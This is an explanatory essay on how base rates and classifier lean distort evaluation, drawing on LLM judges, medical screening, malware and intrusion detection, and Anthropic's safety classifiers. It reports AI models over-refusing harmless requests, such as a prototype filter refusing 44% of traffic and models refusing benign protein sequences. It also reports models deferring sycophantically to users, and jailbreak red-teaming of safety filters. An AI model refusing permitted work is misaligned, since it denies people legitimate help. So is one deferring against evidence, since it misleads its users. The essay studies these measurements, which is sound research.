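When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points higher than people's on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. When three were rejections, the rate did not fall by a similar amount. On both datasets, the judge's total errors with three acceptances were within the range for the other example sets, so a developer who checked only its agreement with people would not have noticed the lean.

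The NExT-QA judges that made 69 and 73 errors would differ much more in a skewed mix. If 50 of 1,000 answers were good, the judge given balanced examples would make about 380 errors, and the one given acceptance-heavy examples would make about 720. If 950 were good, they would make about 320 and 100 errors respectively, so the more lenient judge would be more accurate. Ahmad and colleagues did not test such mixes, so their study only implies this harm.

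They attribute the one-way effect to the judge's existing lean toward acceptance, which they say rejection-heavy examples must cancel before they can make the judge strict. The table gives this some support, since the judge's TPR was 6 to 23 points higher than its TNR with balanced examples. But examples that were mostly rejections did not clearly reduce that gap.

The evidence for the asymmetry is also limited. There was only one acceptance-heavy set of examples and one rejection-heavy set, and the acceptance-heavy set had a different mix of question types. In a further test with one example instead of four, scores were 5 to 7 points higher when that example was an acceptance, which suggests that the verdicts themselves had an effect. A stronger skew toward rejection might still lower the acceptance rate. Balancing the examples takes almost no effort, so a developer can do it without waiting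 for a better explanation.

### When a lenient judge gives scores that are too low

A judge that leans toward acceptance can underrate a good system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If a share θ of a system's answers is good, the judge will on average accept

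0.9 · θ + 0.3 · (1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6 · θ.

| True share of good answers | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 99% | 89.4% |

The judge overrates systems with a true accuracy below 75% and underrates those above it. At 75%, the 7.5% of all answers that it wrongly accepts balance the 7.5% that it wrongly rejects. For any judge, this crossover is at

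wrong acceptance rate / (wrong acceptance rate + wrong rejection rate).

This helps explain why the errors in the study of student feedback went in both directions. The 96/25 judge accepts 75% of bad items and rejects 4% of good ones, so its crossover is at about 95%. It therefore slightly overrates a writer whose feedback is 92.5% valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro's crossover is at about 74%, so with its measured error rates it would underrate the same writer by more than 11 points.

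When violations are rare, even this lenient judge can make a safe system look dangerous. Suppose it checks 1,000 responses, 10 of which break a rule. It catches 7 of the violations but wrongly rejects 99 of the 990 good responses, so it reports a violation rate of 10.6% when the true rate is 1%.

Lee and colleagues correct such scores with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using human labels to estimate the judge's error rates. They tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they studied. But none of the seven judges they examined there was accurate enough for the corrected estimates to be as precise as estimates made directly from the same number of human labels.

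A judge with the same error rates for every system still ranks systems correctly on average. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that error rates may differ between systems. Two judges graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology exam questions. For the judge Mistral Large, Youden's J was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, the values were 0.18 and 0.53. On mathematics questions, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance.

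A correction that used one set of error rates for both systems could then be worse than no correction. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, it ranked the two systems in the wrong order with high confidence. A lean measured on one system's answers is therefore only a rough guide to the judge's lean on another's.

### Position bias and repeated votes

The order of two answers can sway even fairly strong judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of the answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and four releases of the larger MiniMax model changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Among the eight judges in the study, the more accurate ones generally changed fewer verdicts.

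As with the reversal tests described earlier, these figures are upper limits on the lean, and they only imply harm in use.

Asking one judge several times helps little. Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of repeated answers from Qwen3-1.7B, which raised accuracy from 46.3% with one answer to 48.2% with five. When a Qwen3 model got a case wrong, it usually got it wrong every time. A preference for the first position can cause this kind of repeated error. Reversing the order, unlike asking again, exposes that preference.

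### Refusals of toxins and of harmless sequences

Refusals can also lean. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) reports a test in which three Claude models screened 844 protein sequences for hazards. The set contained 482 toxins, used as safe stand-ins for more dangerous material, and 362 benign sequences. The models could give a verdict on a sequence or decline to engage with it.

The last three columns of the table apply the measured refusal rates to a stream of a million sequences with one toxin in every thousand.

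| Model | Toxins refused | Benign refused | Toxins refused, of 1,000 | Benign refused, of 999,000 | Share of refusals that are toxins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 828 | about 375,000 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.3% | 6.6% | 763 | about 66,000 | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | none refused |

In the test, 94% of the sequences that Opus refused were toxins, but in the stream, almost 99% of those it refused would be harmless. Sonnet would refuse 65 more toxins than Opus, but also about 309,000 more harmless sequences, or nearly 5,000 for each extra toxin.

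Sonnet leans toward refusing, since its TPR is 20 points higher than its TNR. Opus leans toward answering, since its TNR is 17 points higher than its TPR. But lean explains only part of the difference between them, because Opus was also better at telling toxins from benign sequences. Some of the verdicts the models gave were warnings, and Ali and colleagues also report results that count these together with refusals. On that count, each model caught 83% of the toxins, while Sonnet flagged 37.6% of the benign sequences and Opus 8.0%. Moving Sonnet's threshold could reduce its false alarms, but it would then catch fewer toxins than Opus.

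Haiku engaged with every sequence and allowed all 482 toxins. Like a detector that flags nothing, it would be right on about 99.9% of the hypothetical stream, more often than either of the others.

The projection for Opus is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate on benign sequences is 4.2% to 9.4%, or about 42,000 to 94,000 refusals in the stream. In a separate run on 200 of the same sequences, it gave no verdict on 18 of the 100 benign ones, which would mean about 180,000 benign sequences without a verdict in the stream. These rates are also little evidence about refusals in general, because ordinary chatbot requests look very different from a request to screen a bare protein sequence. The study measured refusals in a mix that was 57% toxins, and the harm at one toxin in a thousand is only inferred from them.

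### Deference to users

A model can lean toward giving way when a user disputes its answer, whether the user is right or wrong. Researchers call excessive deference *sycophancy*. Many tests of it cover only cases where the user is wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, focuses on how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on this measure, even if it also rejected valid corrections.

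Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested how often models adopt suggested answers. Half of the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had first answered correctly, and half were right answers to questions it had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus therefore resisted users' suggestions more, but it was also much less likely to accept a well-supported correction.

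These figures average over right and wrong suggestions. Shapira and colleagues also report the two cases separately for two small open models, measuring the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer. When a user said "I believe the answer is" and named an option, the log-odds for Llama-3.1-8B rose by an average of 5.9 if the user was right and 5.6 if the user was wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average increases were 19.1 and 16.4. Both models shifted strongly toward the user's answer, and almost as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

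If a model adopts right and wrong suggestions equally often, final accuracy on a test with half of each can't reveal the lean. The next table uses the two Claude adoption rates for such a model. It assumes that the model's first answer was wrong whenever the user is right, and right whenever the user is wrong.

| Share of suggestions that are right | Final accuracy if the model adopts 21% | Final accuracy if the model adopts 78% |
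|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 27% | 72% |

A stubborn model does better than a deferential one when users are usually wrong, and worse when they are usually right. This is also a projection, because Shapira and colleagues did not vary how often the suggestions were right, and the Claude models may well have treated right and wrong suggestions differently.

Results from SycEval, an earlier benchmark, also suggest that deference is often useful. According to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), models gave way to users in about 58% of cases, and they changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. That balance depends on how many of their first answers were wrong, so it doesn't show that the models were good at recognising a valid objection.

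Shapira and colleagues found that attempts to reduce sycophancy mostly shifted the models' lean away from agreeing with users, even when the users were right. Prompts that warned the models about deferring to users also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Setting 1,000 of Llama's weights to zero cut the effect of a user's wrong suggestion by about a third, but it cut the effect of a right one by half. The balance was better for Qwen, where the effect of wrong suggestions fell by 42% and that of right ones by 30%.

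A threshold also caused problems in detecting deference from a model's internal activations. A simple classifier trained on cases where the user suggested a wrong answer at the start was 99% accurate on new questions with the same kind of suggestion. When users instead objected after the model had answered, its accuracy fell to 51%, no better than guessing, but its AUC was still 0.79. An evaluator with labelled examples of the new kind could so recover part of the lost accuracy by choosing a new threshold.

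## Evidence from medical screening, visual search and intrusion detection

Computer security, cancer screening and airport security all involve searching many ordinary cases for a few that matter. Researchers in these fields ran into the base-rate problem long before anyone used a language model as a judge. Some also compared results at balanced and realistic base rates, which few of the language-model studies did.

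### How rare a false alarm has to be

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network for signs of an attack. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) calculates how low such a system's false positive rate must be before an operator should believe its alarms.

Axelsson's example is a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. Axelsson assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records. Intrusions therefore affect 20 records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If every ten records form one event, the system classifies 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. The precision formula gives the last column of the table.

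| TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Share of alarms that are intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 100.00% | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 85.00% | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 99.95% | 2% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 84.95% | 1.4% |

A false positive rate (FPR) of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day, which one security officer might just have time to check. But with at most two real intrusions among them, Axelsson expected that the officer would soon stop caring. Nobody had studied this in computer security, but research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device if half of its alarms were false. Axelsson therefore concluded that the FPR had to be below about 1 in 100,000.

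Balanced accuracy is almost useless for checking this requirement. Cutting the 70% detector's FPR from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 makes its alarms about 40 times as likely to be real, but raises its balanced accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Raising its TPR to 100% adds 15 percentage points but has much less effect on how likely an alarm is to be real. The test set would also have to be large, because an evaluator would need about 300,000 harmless events with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the FPR is below 1 in 100,000.

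Several of the detectors that Axelsson reviewed had FPRs 10 to 1,000 times too high. The best detectors of known attack patterns came close to the target, but Axelsson doubted that they would keep doing so in the field. In one large evaluation, new kinds of attack sharply lowered the detectors' TPR but left their FPR about the same. Axelsson suspected that the FPR was stable only because the harmless traffic had not changed between training and test.

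The argument remains relevant. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that people in the field still had no clear idea what a low false alarm rate was.

The same problem arises in the newer field of detecting when an attacker has hijacked an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector called LR-C, which had an AUC of 0.879. With a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At the same error rates, its precision would be 0.4% if one run in 1,000 were an attack and about 80% if half the runs were attacks.

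These differences come only from the base rate, because the study reweighted the same runs. In another comparison, it kept the share of attacks at 2% and varied the type of harmless run. LR-C's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard cases.

Reweighting simulates rare attacks more precisely than discarding attacks does, because it keeps every attack in the calculation. An earlier version of the study discarded attacks until they made up only 2% of the runs, and its confidence interval for LR-C was about two and a half times as wide as the one from reweighting.

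### Malware and vulnerable code at realistic ratios

The clearest example of an effect due only to the base rate comes from malware detection. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (*TESSERACT*, 2024) trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018. They kept all the malware in the test set and removed harmless apps at random, which raised the share of malware without changing what either kind of app was like. As that share rose, the true positive rate stayed level and precision increased.

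They trained one version of Drebin, a well-known detector, on data that was 90% malware and another on data that was 10% malware. They report each version's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, at two base rates. The TPR and FPR in the table are estimates calculated from each pair of F1 scores.

| Malware in training data | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | F1 at 90% malware | F1 at 10% malware |
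|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 20% | 74% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 36% | 2% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Training on mostly malware made Drebin, an Android malware detector, more likely to flag apps. That version would score higher on a balanced test, but at 10% malware, which Kan and colleagues consider realistic for Android, it has a lower F1 and a precision of about 27%, compared with 67% for the other version. A security team that mainly wanted to avoid missing malware might still choose it. The realistic base rate also depends on the task, and Kan and colleagues cite evidence that most web addresses involved in software downloads are malicious.

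Some of the losses in the study came from new malware becoming harder to recognise, rather than from the base rate. When Kan and colleagues mixed apps from all years in training and testing, the version trained on 10% malware had an F1 of 0.85 at 10% malware. When it had to classify apps from later years, its F1 was 0.47 at the same base rate.

Software vulnerability detectors, which look for code that an attacker could exploit, have a similar history. According to the survey *Direction for Detection* (2024), the most widely used dataset in the field, Devign, has an unrealistic balance of vulnerable and harmless code. In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024), Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues built a test set from the full code of ten projects, including Linux and the Chromium browser. The set has 1,110 functions with known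 vulnerabilities and about 913,000 others, a base rate of 0.12%.

One detector, LineVul, had a precision of 96% on its original test set and 1% on the new test of the full code, where it raised 114,629 false alarms. Its true positive rate rose slightly, from 84% to 90%. The published accuracy, precision and true positive rate imply that its false positive rate (FPR) rose from about 1% to about 11%. If the FPR had stayed at 1%, the lower base rate alone would have reduced precision to roughly 10%. The rest of the fall came from a higher FPR on code that the original test hadn't represented.

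Chakraborty and colleagues also report that LineVul's AUC fell from 85% to 58%. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, since a score that gives a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 11% must have an AUC of at least 80%. The estimated FPRs are better evidence that the cases became harder. Precision may also be somewhat higher than it looks, because some flagged functions could contain unreported vulnerabilities.

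Retraining on the new data mostly changed which answer LineVul leaned toward. When trained on the realistic mix, it learned to call almost everything safe, so it was 99% accurate but had a true positive rate of 0%. When trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe examples, it had a true positive rate of 99% but a precision of only 11%.

The problem persists in more recent work. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested common remedies for rare positives on nine datasets. Some raised precision and others raised TPR, but none was best on every measure, roughly as one would expect if the remedies mainly moved the threshold. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) ran detectors built on language models over large, current projects and used the AI coding tool Codex to check a sample of the reports.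 A large share of the reports were false. Traditional tools often produced many more warnings, and most of those were also false.

### The mammography problem

The best-known medical example is a problem the physician David Eddy described in 1982. One per cent of the women in a group have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 10% of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive mammogram to have cancer?

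In a screening problem given to physicians, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. So do 99 of the 990 women without cancer. Only 8 of the 107 women who test positive therefore have cancer, or about 7.5%, but most of the physicians answered about 75%. That answer is close to the test's sensitivity of 80%, as we would expect if they had ignored how rare the cancer was, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. It would be correct if about 27% of the women had cancer instead of 1%.

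The problem is a pure base-rate effect by construction, because the two error rates are fixed. For radiologists reading real mammograms, they are not.

### The same mammograms in two settings

Studies of radiologists often use *enriched* case sets, to which researchers have added cases of disease. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared decisions on such a set with those that radiologists had made on the same images in routine screening. The set contained 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three other radiologists read the images as one list, without knowing how many of the women had cancer. They read the list once without help and again, at least six weeks later, with advice from a commercial AI system.

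*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the rate of cancer in North American screening as three or four per 1,000 women. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the measured rates to 100,000 women, 400 of whom have cancer.

| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Cancers found, of 400 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 61% | 98% | 80% | 245 | 1,600 |
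| Enriched list, no AI | 81% | 67% | 74% | 324 | 32,600 |
| Enriched list, with AI | 75% | 86% | 80% | 300 | 13,900 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 82% | 275 | 3,900 |

A hospital that used the enriched list to predict how its radiologists would perform in screening would overestimate their false alarms by a factor of about 20, and would also overestimate how many cancers they would find. Routine screening and the AI-assisted readings had almost the same balanced accuracy, but their projected false alarms differ by a factor of nearly nine.

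Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the list and unconsciously began to flag more cases. That can't be the whole explanation. If the decisions follow the two normal curves used earlier, d′ was about 2.4 in routine screening and 1.3 on the enriched list without AI, so the radiologists were also worse at telling cancer from non-cancer. They read the same mammograms as the original readers, but they were different people and had no earlier images, biopsy histories or reports of symptoms.

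The AI's threshold stayed at the value an earlier study had set to match the specificity of an average radiologist in routine screening. On the enriched list, the AI's specificity was 96%, the same as that of the original readers before they discussed the flagged cases. Of the women it flagged on that list, 95% had cancer. With the same error rates, about 6.5% of the women it flagged in the projected screening population would have cancer.

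An American study tried to keep the cases the same while changing how common cancer was. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at about 1%. Later, six of the hospital's radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session.

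The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers, so those cancers were clearly visible. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, which may have affected their decisions. Evans and colleagues argue that no perfect comparison is possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

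These rates imply that the criterion c moved by about 0.44 between the two settings. Minimizing the number of errors would have required a shift of nearly 3. The radiologists were right to shift less, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

### Why people miss rare targets

Laboratory experiments can change how often a target appears while keeping everything else the same. In the experiment that started this line of research, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target. When the researchers cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

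In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues repeated the test with guns and knives in simulated X-rays of baggage. Misses again rose considerably when the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. The main cause was a shift in criterion, meaning people became less willing to call an unclear object a weapon. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar findings for trained airport screeners and for drivers watching for road hazards, and reports that the effect was hard to reduce in much of the research on remedies.

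How often each type of target appears may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players scanned baggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see.

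People sometimes become more willing to report a target when it becomes rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the share from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 10%. When people were told after each answer whether they were right, they became less willing to say "blue". Without this feedback, the same people became more willing to say it. Their ability to tell the colors apart (d′) hardly changed in either condition.

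Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice a growing share of false alarms among their mistakes, while people without it notice only that they seldom say "yes" and try to compensate. When the session with feedback came first, people kept some of their reluctance to say "yes" in the session without it. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, this carry-over eliminated the shift toward "yes" that otherwise occurred without feedback. A human moderator who seldom learns whether a decision was right could therefore drift toward flagging too much, though these experiments did not test moderation.

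A shift in the criterion may not be the only cause of the misses. In experiments where people could correct their last answer, they caught many of their own mistakes, which suggests they had answered too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention, based on a study of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, asking people to flag more readily would recover few of the missed targets and add false alarms.

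### Fixed thresholds and human reviewers

A balanced test can mislead an evaluator about classifiers and people for different reasons. A classifier with a fixed threshold keeps its TPR and FPR under label shift, so an evaluator can calculate its live precision from a balanced test. A person's TPR and FPR may change with the base rate, so the same calculation can fail even if the cases are identical. A language model may fall between the two, since Laubrock's models changed their judgments when the prompt stated a base rate.

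The distinction matters when people review what a classifier has flagged, because the classifier changes the base rate they see. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to flag more cases in a pile that an AI has marked as high-risk, and fewer in one marked as low-risk. They would then be more likely to miss the cancers that the AI had wrongly marked as low-risk.

The AI's advice can also move a reader's threshold directly. In the Swedish study, individual readers changed 168 decisions from positive to negative after seeing the AI's advice, and six from negative to positive. Of the 168 changes, 111 were correct and 57 dismissed a cancer. After the readers had discussed their flagged cases, the AI's help had led to 71 fewer false alarms and 23 fewer detected cancers. That is about three false alarms avoided for each additional cancer missed on the enriched list, but it would be nearly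 800 in the projected screening population.

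## Safety classifiers in live use

Companies that run chatbots filter for harmful requests, which are probably much rarer than cancer in a screening clinic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains separate classifiers to stop Claude from helping people build chemical or biological weapons or attack computer systems. Nearly all the traffic these classifiers check is harmless, and Anthropic has published several figures on how often they interrupt it. The figures show how a lean toward flagging affects harmless traffic, but they aren't examples of a balanced test misleading a developer, because Anthropic knew about the lean and chose it.

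### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the early versions in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They start from a *constitution*, a list of rules about which topics Claude may and may not help with. They then train classifiers on example conversations that a language model writes using these rules. One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it and can cut it off partway.

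Sharma and colleagues prioritized robustness above all else in the prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to defeat it and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the filter on nearly every question in a field. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of trying. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, a rate Sharma and colleagues call impractically high.

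An improved version refused about 1.74%. It also stopped more of the attacks in a sample from the earlier contest. Raising the threshold alone would have let more attacks through, so Anthropic must have made other changes. The comparison somewhat favours the newer version, since the attackers had designed their prompts to beat the prototype.

Some of the improvement came from harmless examples. Sharma and colleagues also wrote a list of permitted topics, such as household chemicals and school laboratory work, and generated training conversations from it. In a separate test, adding these conversations raised the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, probably because Anthropic sets the thresholds using harmless requests. A classifier that gives those requests lower scores can use a lower threshold and catch more attacks without refusing more harmless requests.

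The third version covered only chemical weapons. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. That count is small enough that, from sampling error alone, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. This version blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of types it had not been trained on, while Claude without the classifiers refused 14%.

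A balanced test would have revealed the prototype's problem but, as with Axelsson's intrusion detectors, would barely show the later progress. If a filter catches 95% of attacks, cutting its false positive rate from 1.74% to 0.38% raises its balanced accuracy by only 0.7 points, but prevents about 13,600 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

### Setting thresholds by capping false positives

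Sharma and colleagues did not choose their thresholds by maximising an average of the two error rates. For the chemical-weapons version, they tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- On conversations of several turns from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations, the FPR could rise by at most 0.5 points above that of Claude alone.
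- On single WildChat questions, the FPR could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, which tests how often models refuse harmless requests, the FPR could rise by at most 5 points.

Statisticians call this approach, which caps one error rate and then minimises the other, the Neyman–Pearson criterion. It doesn't require estimates of the base rate or of the harm each kind of error does, and nobody knows either well for chemical weapons. The cap still reflects a judgment about harm, because a limit of 0.5% means accepting up to 5,000 interruptions in a million harmless conversations. Developers can see and debate that number, whereas the relative harm that balanced accuracy implicitly assigns to the two errors is easy to overlook.

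A cap on the refusal rate applies only to traffic like the conversations used to set it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tuned two later filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In production, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. The filters guarded different Claude models, so their users may also have differed.

The kind of harmless request can matter far more than this. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. The FPR was 1.50% on questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult graduate-level problems. Both sets have a base rate of zero, so the base rate can't explain the difference. The table shows the FPR for different mixtures of the two sets.

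| Share of questions at GPQA level | FPR |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 13.8% |
| 100% | 26.1% |

A filter that rarely blocks students by mistake could therefore be nearly unusable for research chemists. When Sharma and colleagues held robustness fixed, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. They conclude that the smaller ones did not understand the chemistry well enough, which is a problem of discrimination. Raising the threshold would help the chemists but also let more attacks through.

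Ordinary users' chemistry questions fall between the two sets. Claude itself refused 3.6% of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals on general Claude.ai traffic. A language model selected these conversations by topic, so a few may have been harmful, which makes the 3.4% a flag rate rather than a false-positive rate.

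### Cascades

Cunningham and colleagues use two classifiers in sequence, an arrangement called a *cascade*. A small classifier, the screen, checks every exchange between a user and Claude and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate main classifier. Only the main classifier can refuse. A false alarm from the screen uses a little computing time and the user never notices it, so the screen can lean heavily toward flagging. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests. At that threshold, the screen passed on about 10% of traffic.

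The screen changes the base rate for the main classifier. Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, and the screen sends 100,000 of the million to the main classifier, including 98 of the harmful ones. The base rate is 1 in 10,000 before the screen and about 1 in 1,000 after it. In general, the screen multiplies the base rate by its TPR divided by its flag rate. A screen that flags 10% of traffic can therefore raise the base rate at most tenfold.

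If the main classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones, the cascade improves precision considerably:

| | Main classifier on all traffic | Main classifier after the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges it reads | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful exchanges refused | 95 | 93 |
| Harmless exchanges refused | about 4,000 | about 400 |
| Precision | 2.3% | 19% |

This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that the main classifier is as accurate on the exchanges the screen flags as on the rest. The harmless exchanges it flags already look suspicious, so the main classifier is more likely to refuse them too. In the extreme case, the screen flags every harmless exchange that the main classifier would have refused on its own, and the cascade prevents no false alarms.

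Anthropic's production figures are closer to that extreme. A single classifier refused 0.038% of queries, and the cascade refused 0.036%. The comparison is loose because the cascade used a newer main classifier, but most of its benefit evidently came from needing less than a fifth of the computing power, partly because of the newer models. The screen uses about a third as much computing power per query as the main classifier, but the main classifier processes only a tenth of the traffic, so the screen accounts for roughly 77% of the cascade's total.

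A cascade can also miss harmful exchanges that the main classifier would have caught. In the example, the screen missed two of the 100 harmful exchanges, and the main classifier then missed five more. A developer who tests the main classifier alone would overestimate the whole system's TPR.

OpenAI also uses two stages, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, the first is a fast classifier that checks only whether content is about biology. The second stage has to separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology, so a developer would need to measure its FPR on biology questions. The chemistry results suggest that an FPR measured on general chat could be far too low.

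### A month of shadow deployment

In the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the screen with a *linear probe*, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations Claude has already computed while answering and adds almost no computation. When the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

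From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran this version in a *shadow deployment*, scoring live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

A shadow deployment measures the flag rate at the real base rate and mix of harmless requests, before false alarms affect any user. It can't show how people will react to being blocked. A user may reword a blocked question several times, and an attacker may keep changing a prompt until it gets through. Both would change the traffic the classifier has to judge.

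In its announcement, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 and reports a drop of 87%. Part of that drop probably comes from differences in what Anthropic measured. The older figure is an increase in refused conversations, while the newer one is a share of queries. If every conversation contained ten queries and the flags fell at random, 0.05% of queries would affect about 0.5% of conversations. (Flags tend to cluster, so the true share would be lower.)

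A closer comparison is with the paper's own implementation of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production queries. The new system refused about a third fewer, but the two intermediate designs refused fewer than either. The new system's clearer advantages were its cost, about 3.5% of the older design's, and possibly its resistance to attack.

### Flag rates, false positives and misses

The same announcement describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues call it a flag rate, which includes any harmful queries the system caught. As in the earlier example of a 1.2% flag rate, the FPR can lie anywhere in a range that depends on the base rate. This makes little difference for the prototype, whose 44% flag rate would mean an FPR between 43.4% and 44.4% even if 1% of its traffic were harmful. It may matter a lot for the newest system. If 5 in 10,000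 queries were harmful, its 0.05% flag rate would be consistent with an FPR anywhere from zero to 0.05%.

A flag rate also limits precision to at most π divided by the flag rate. The next table assumes that 100 items in a million are harmful and that the filter catches them all. An item is a query or a conversation, depending on the figure.

| Filter | Flag rate | Flags per million | Highest possible precision |
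|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 44% | 440,000 | 0.02% |
| Improved version | 1.74% | 17,400 | 0.6% |
| Final cascade | 0.05% | 500 | 20% |

The base rate in the table is a guess. If only 1 item in a million were harmful, at least 499 of the final cascade's 500 flags would be false.

Neither paper gives a miss rate for live traffic. Measuring one would require people to search for harmful requests among those the filter passed. Cunningham and colleagues instead report how often paid attackers found a serious weakness, meaning a method that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

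| System | Serious weaknesses | Attackers' queries | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final cascade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

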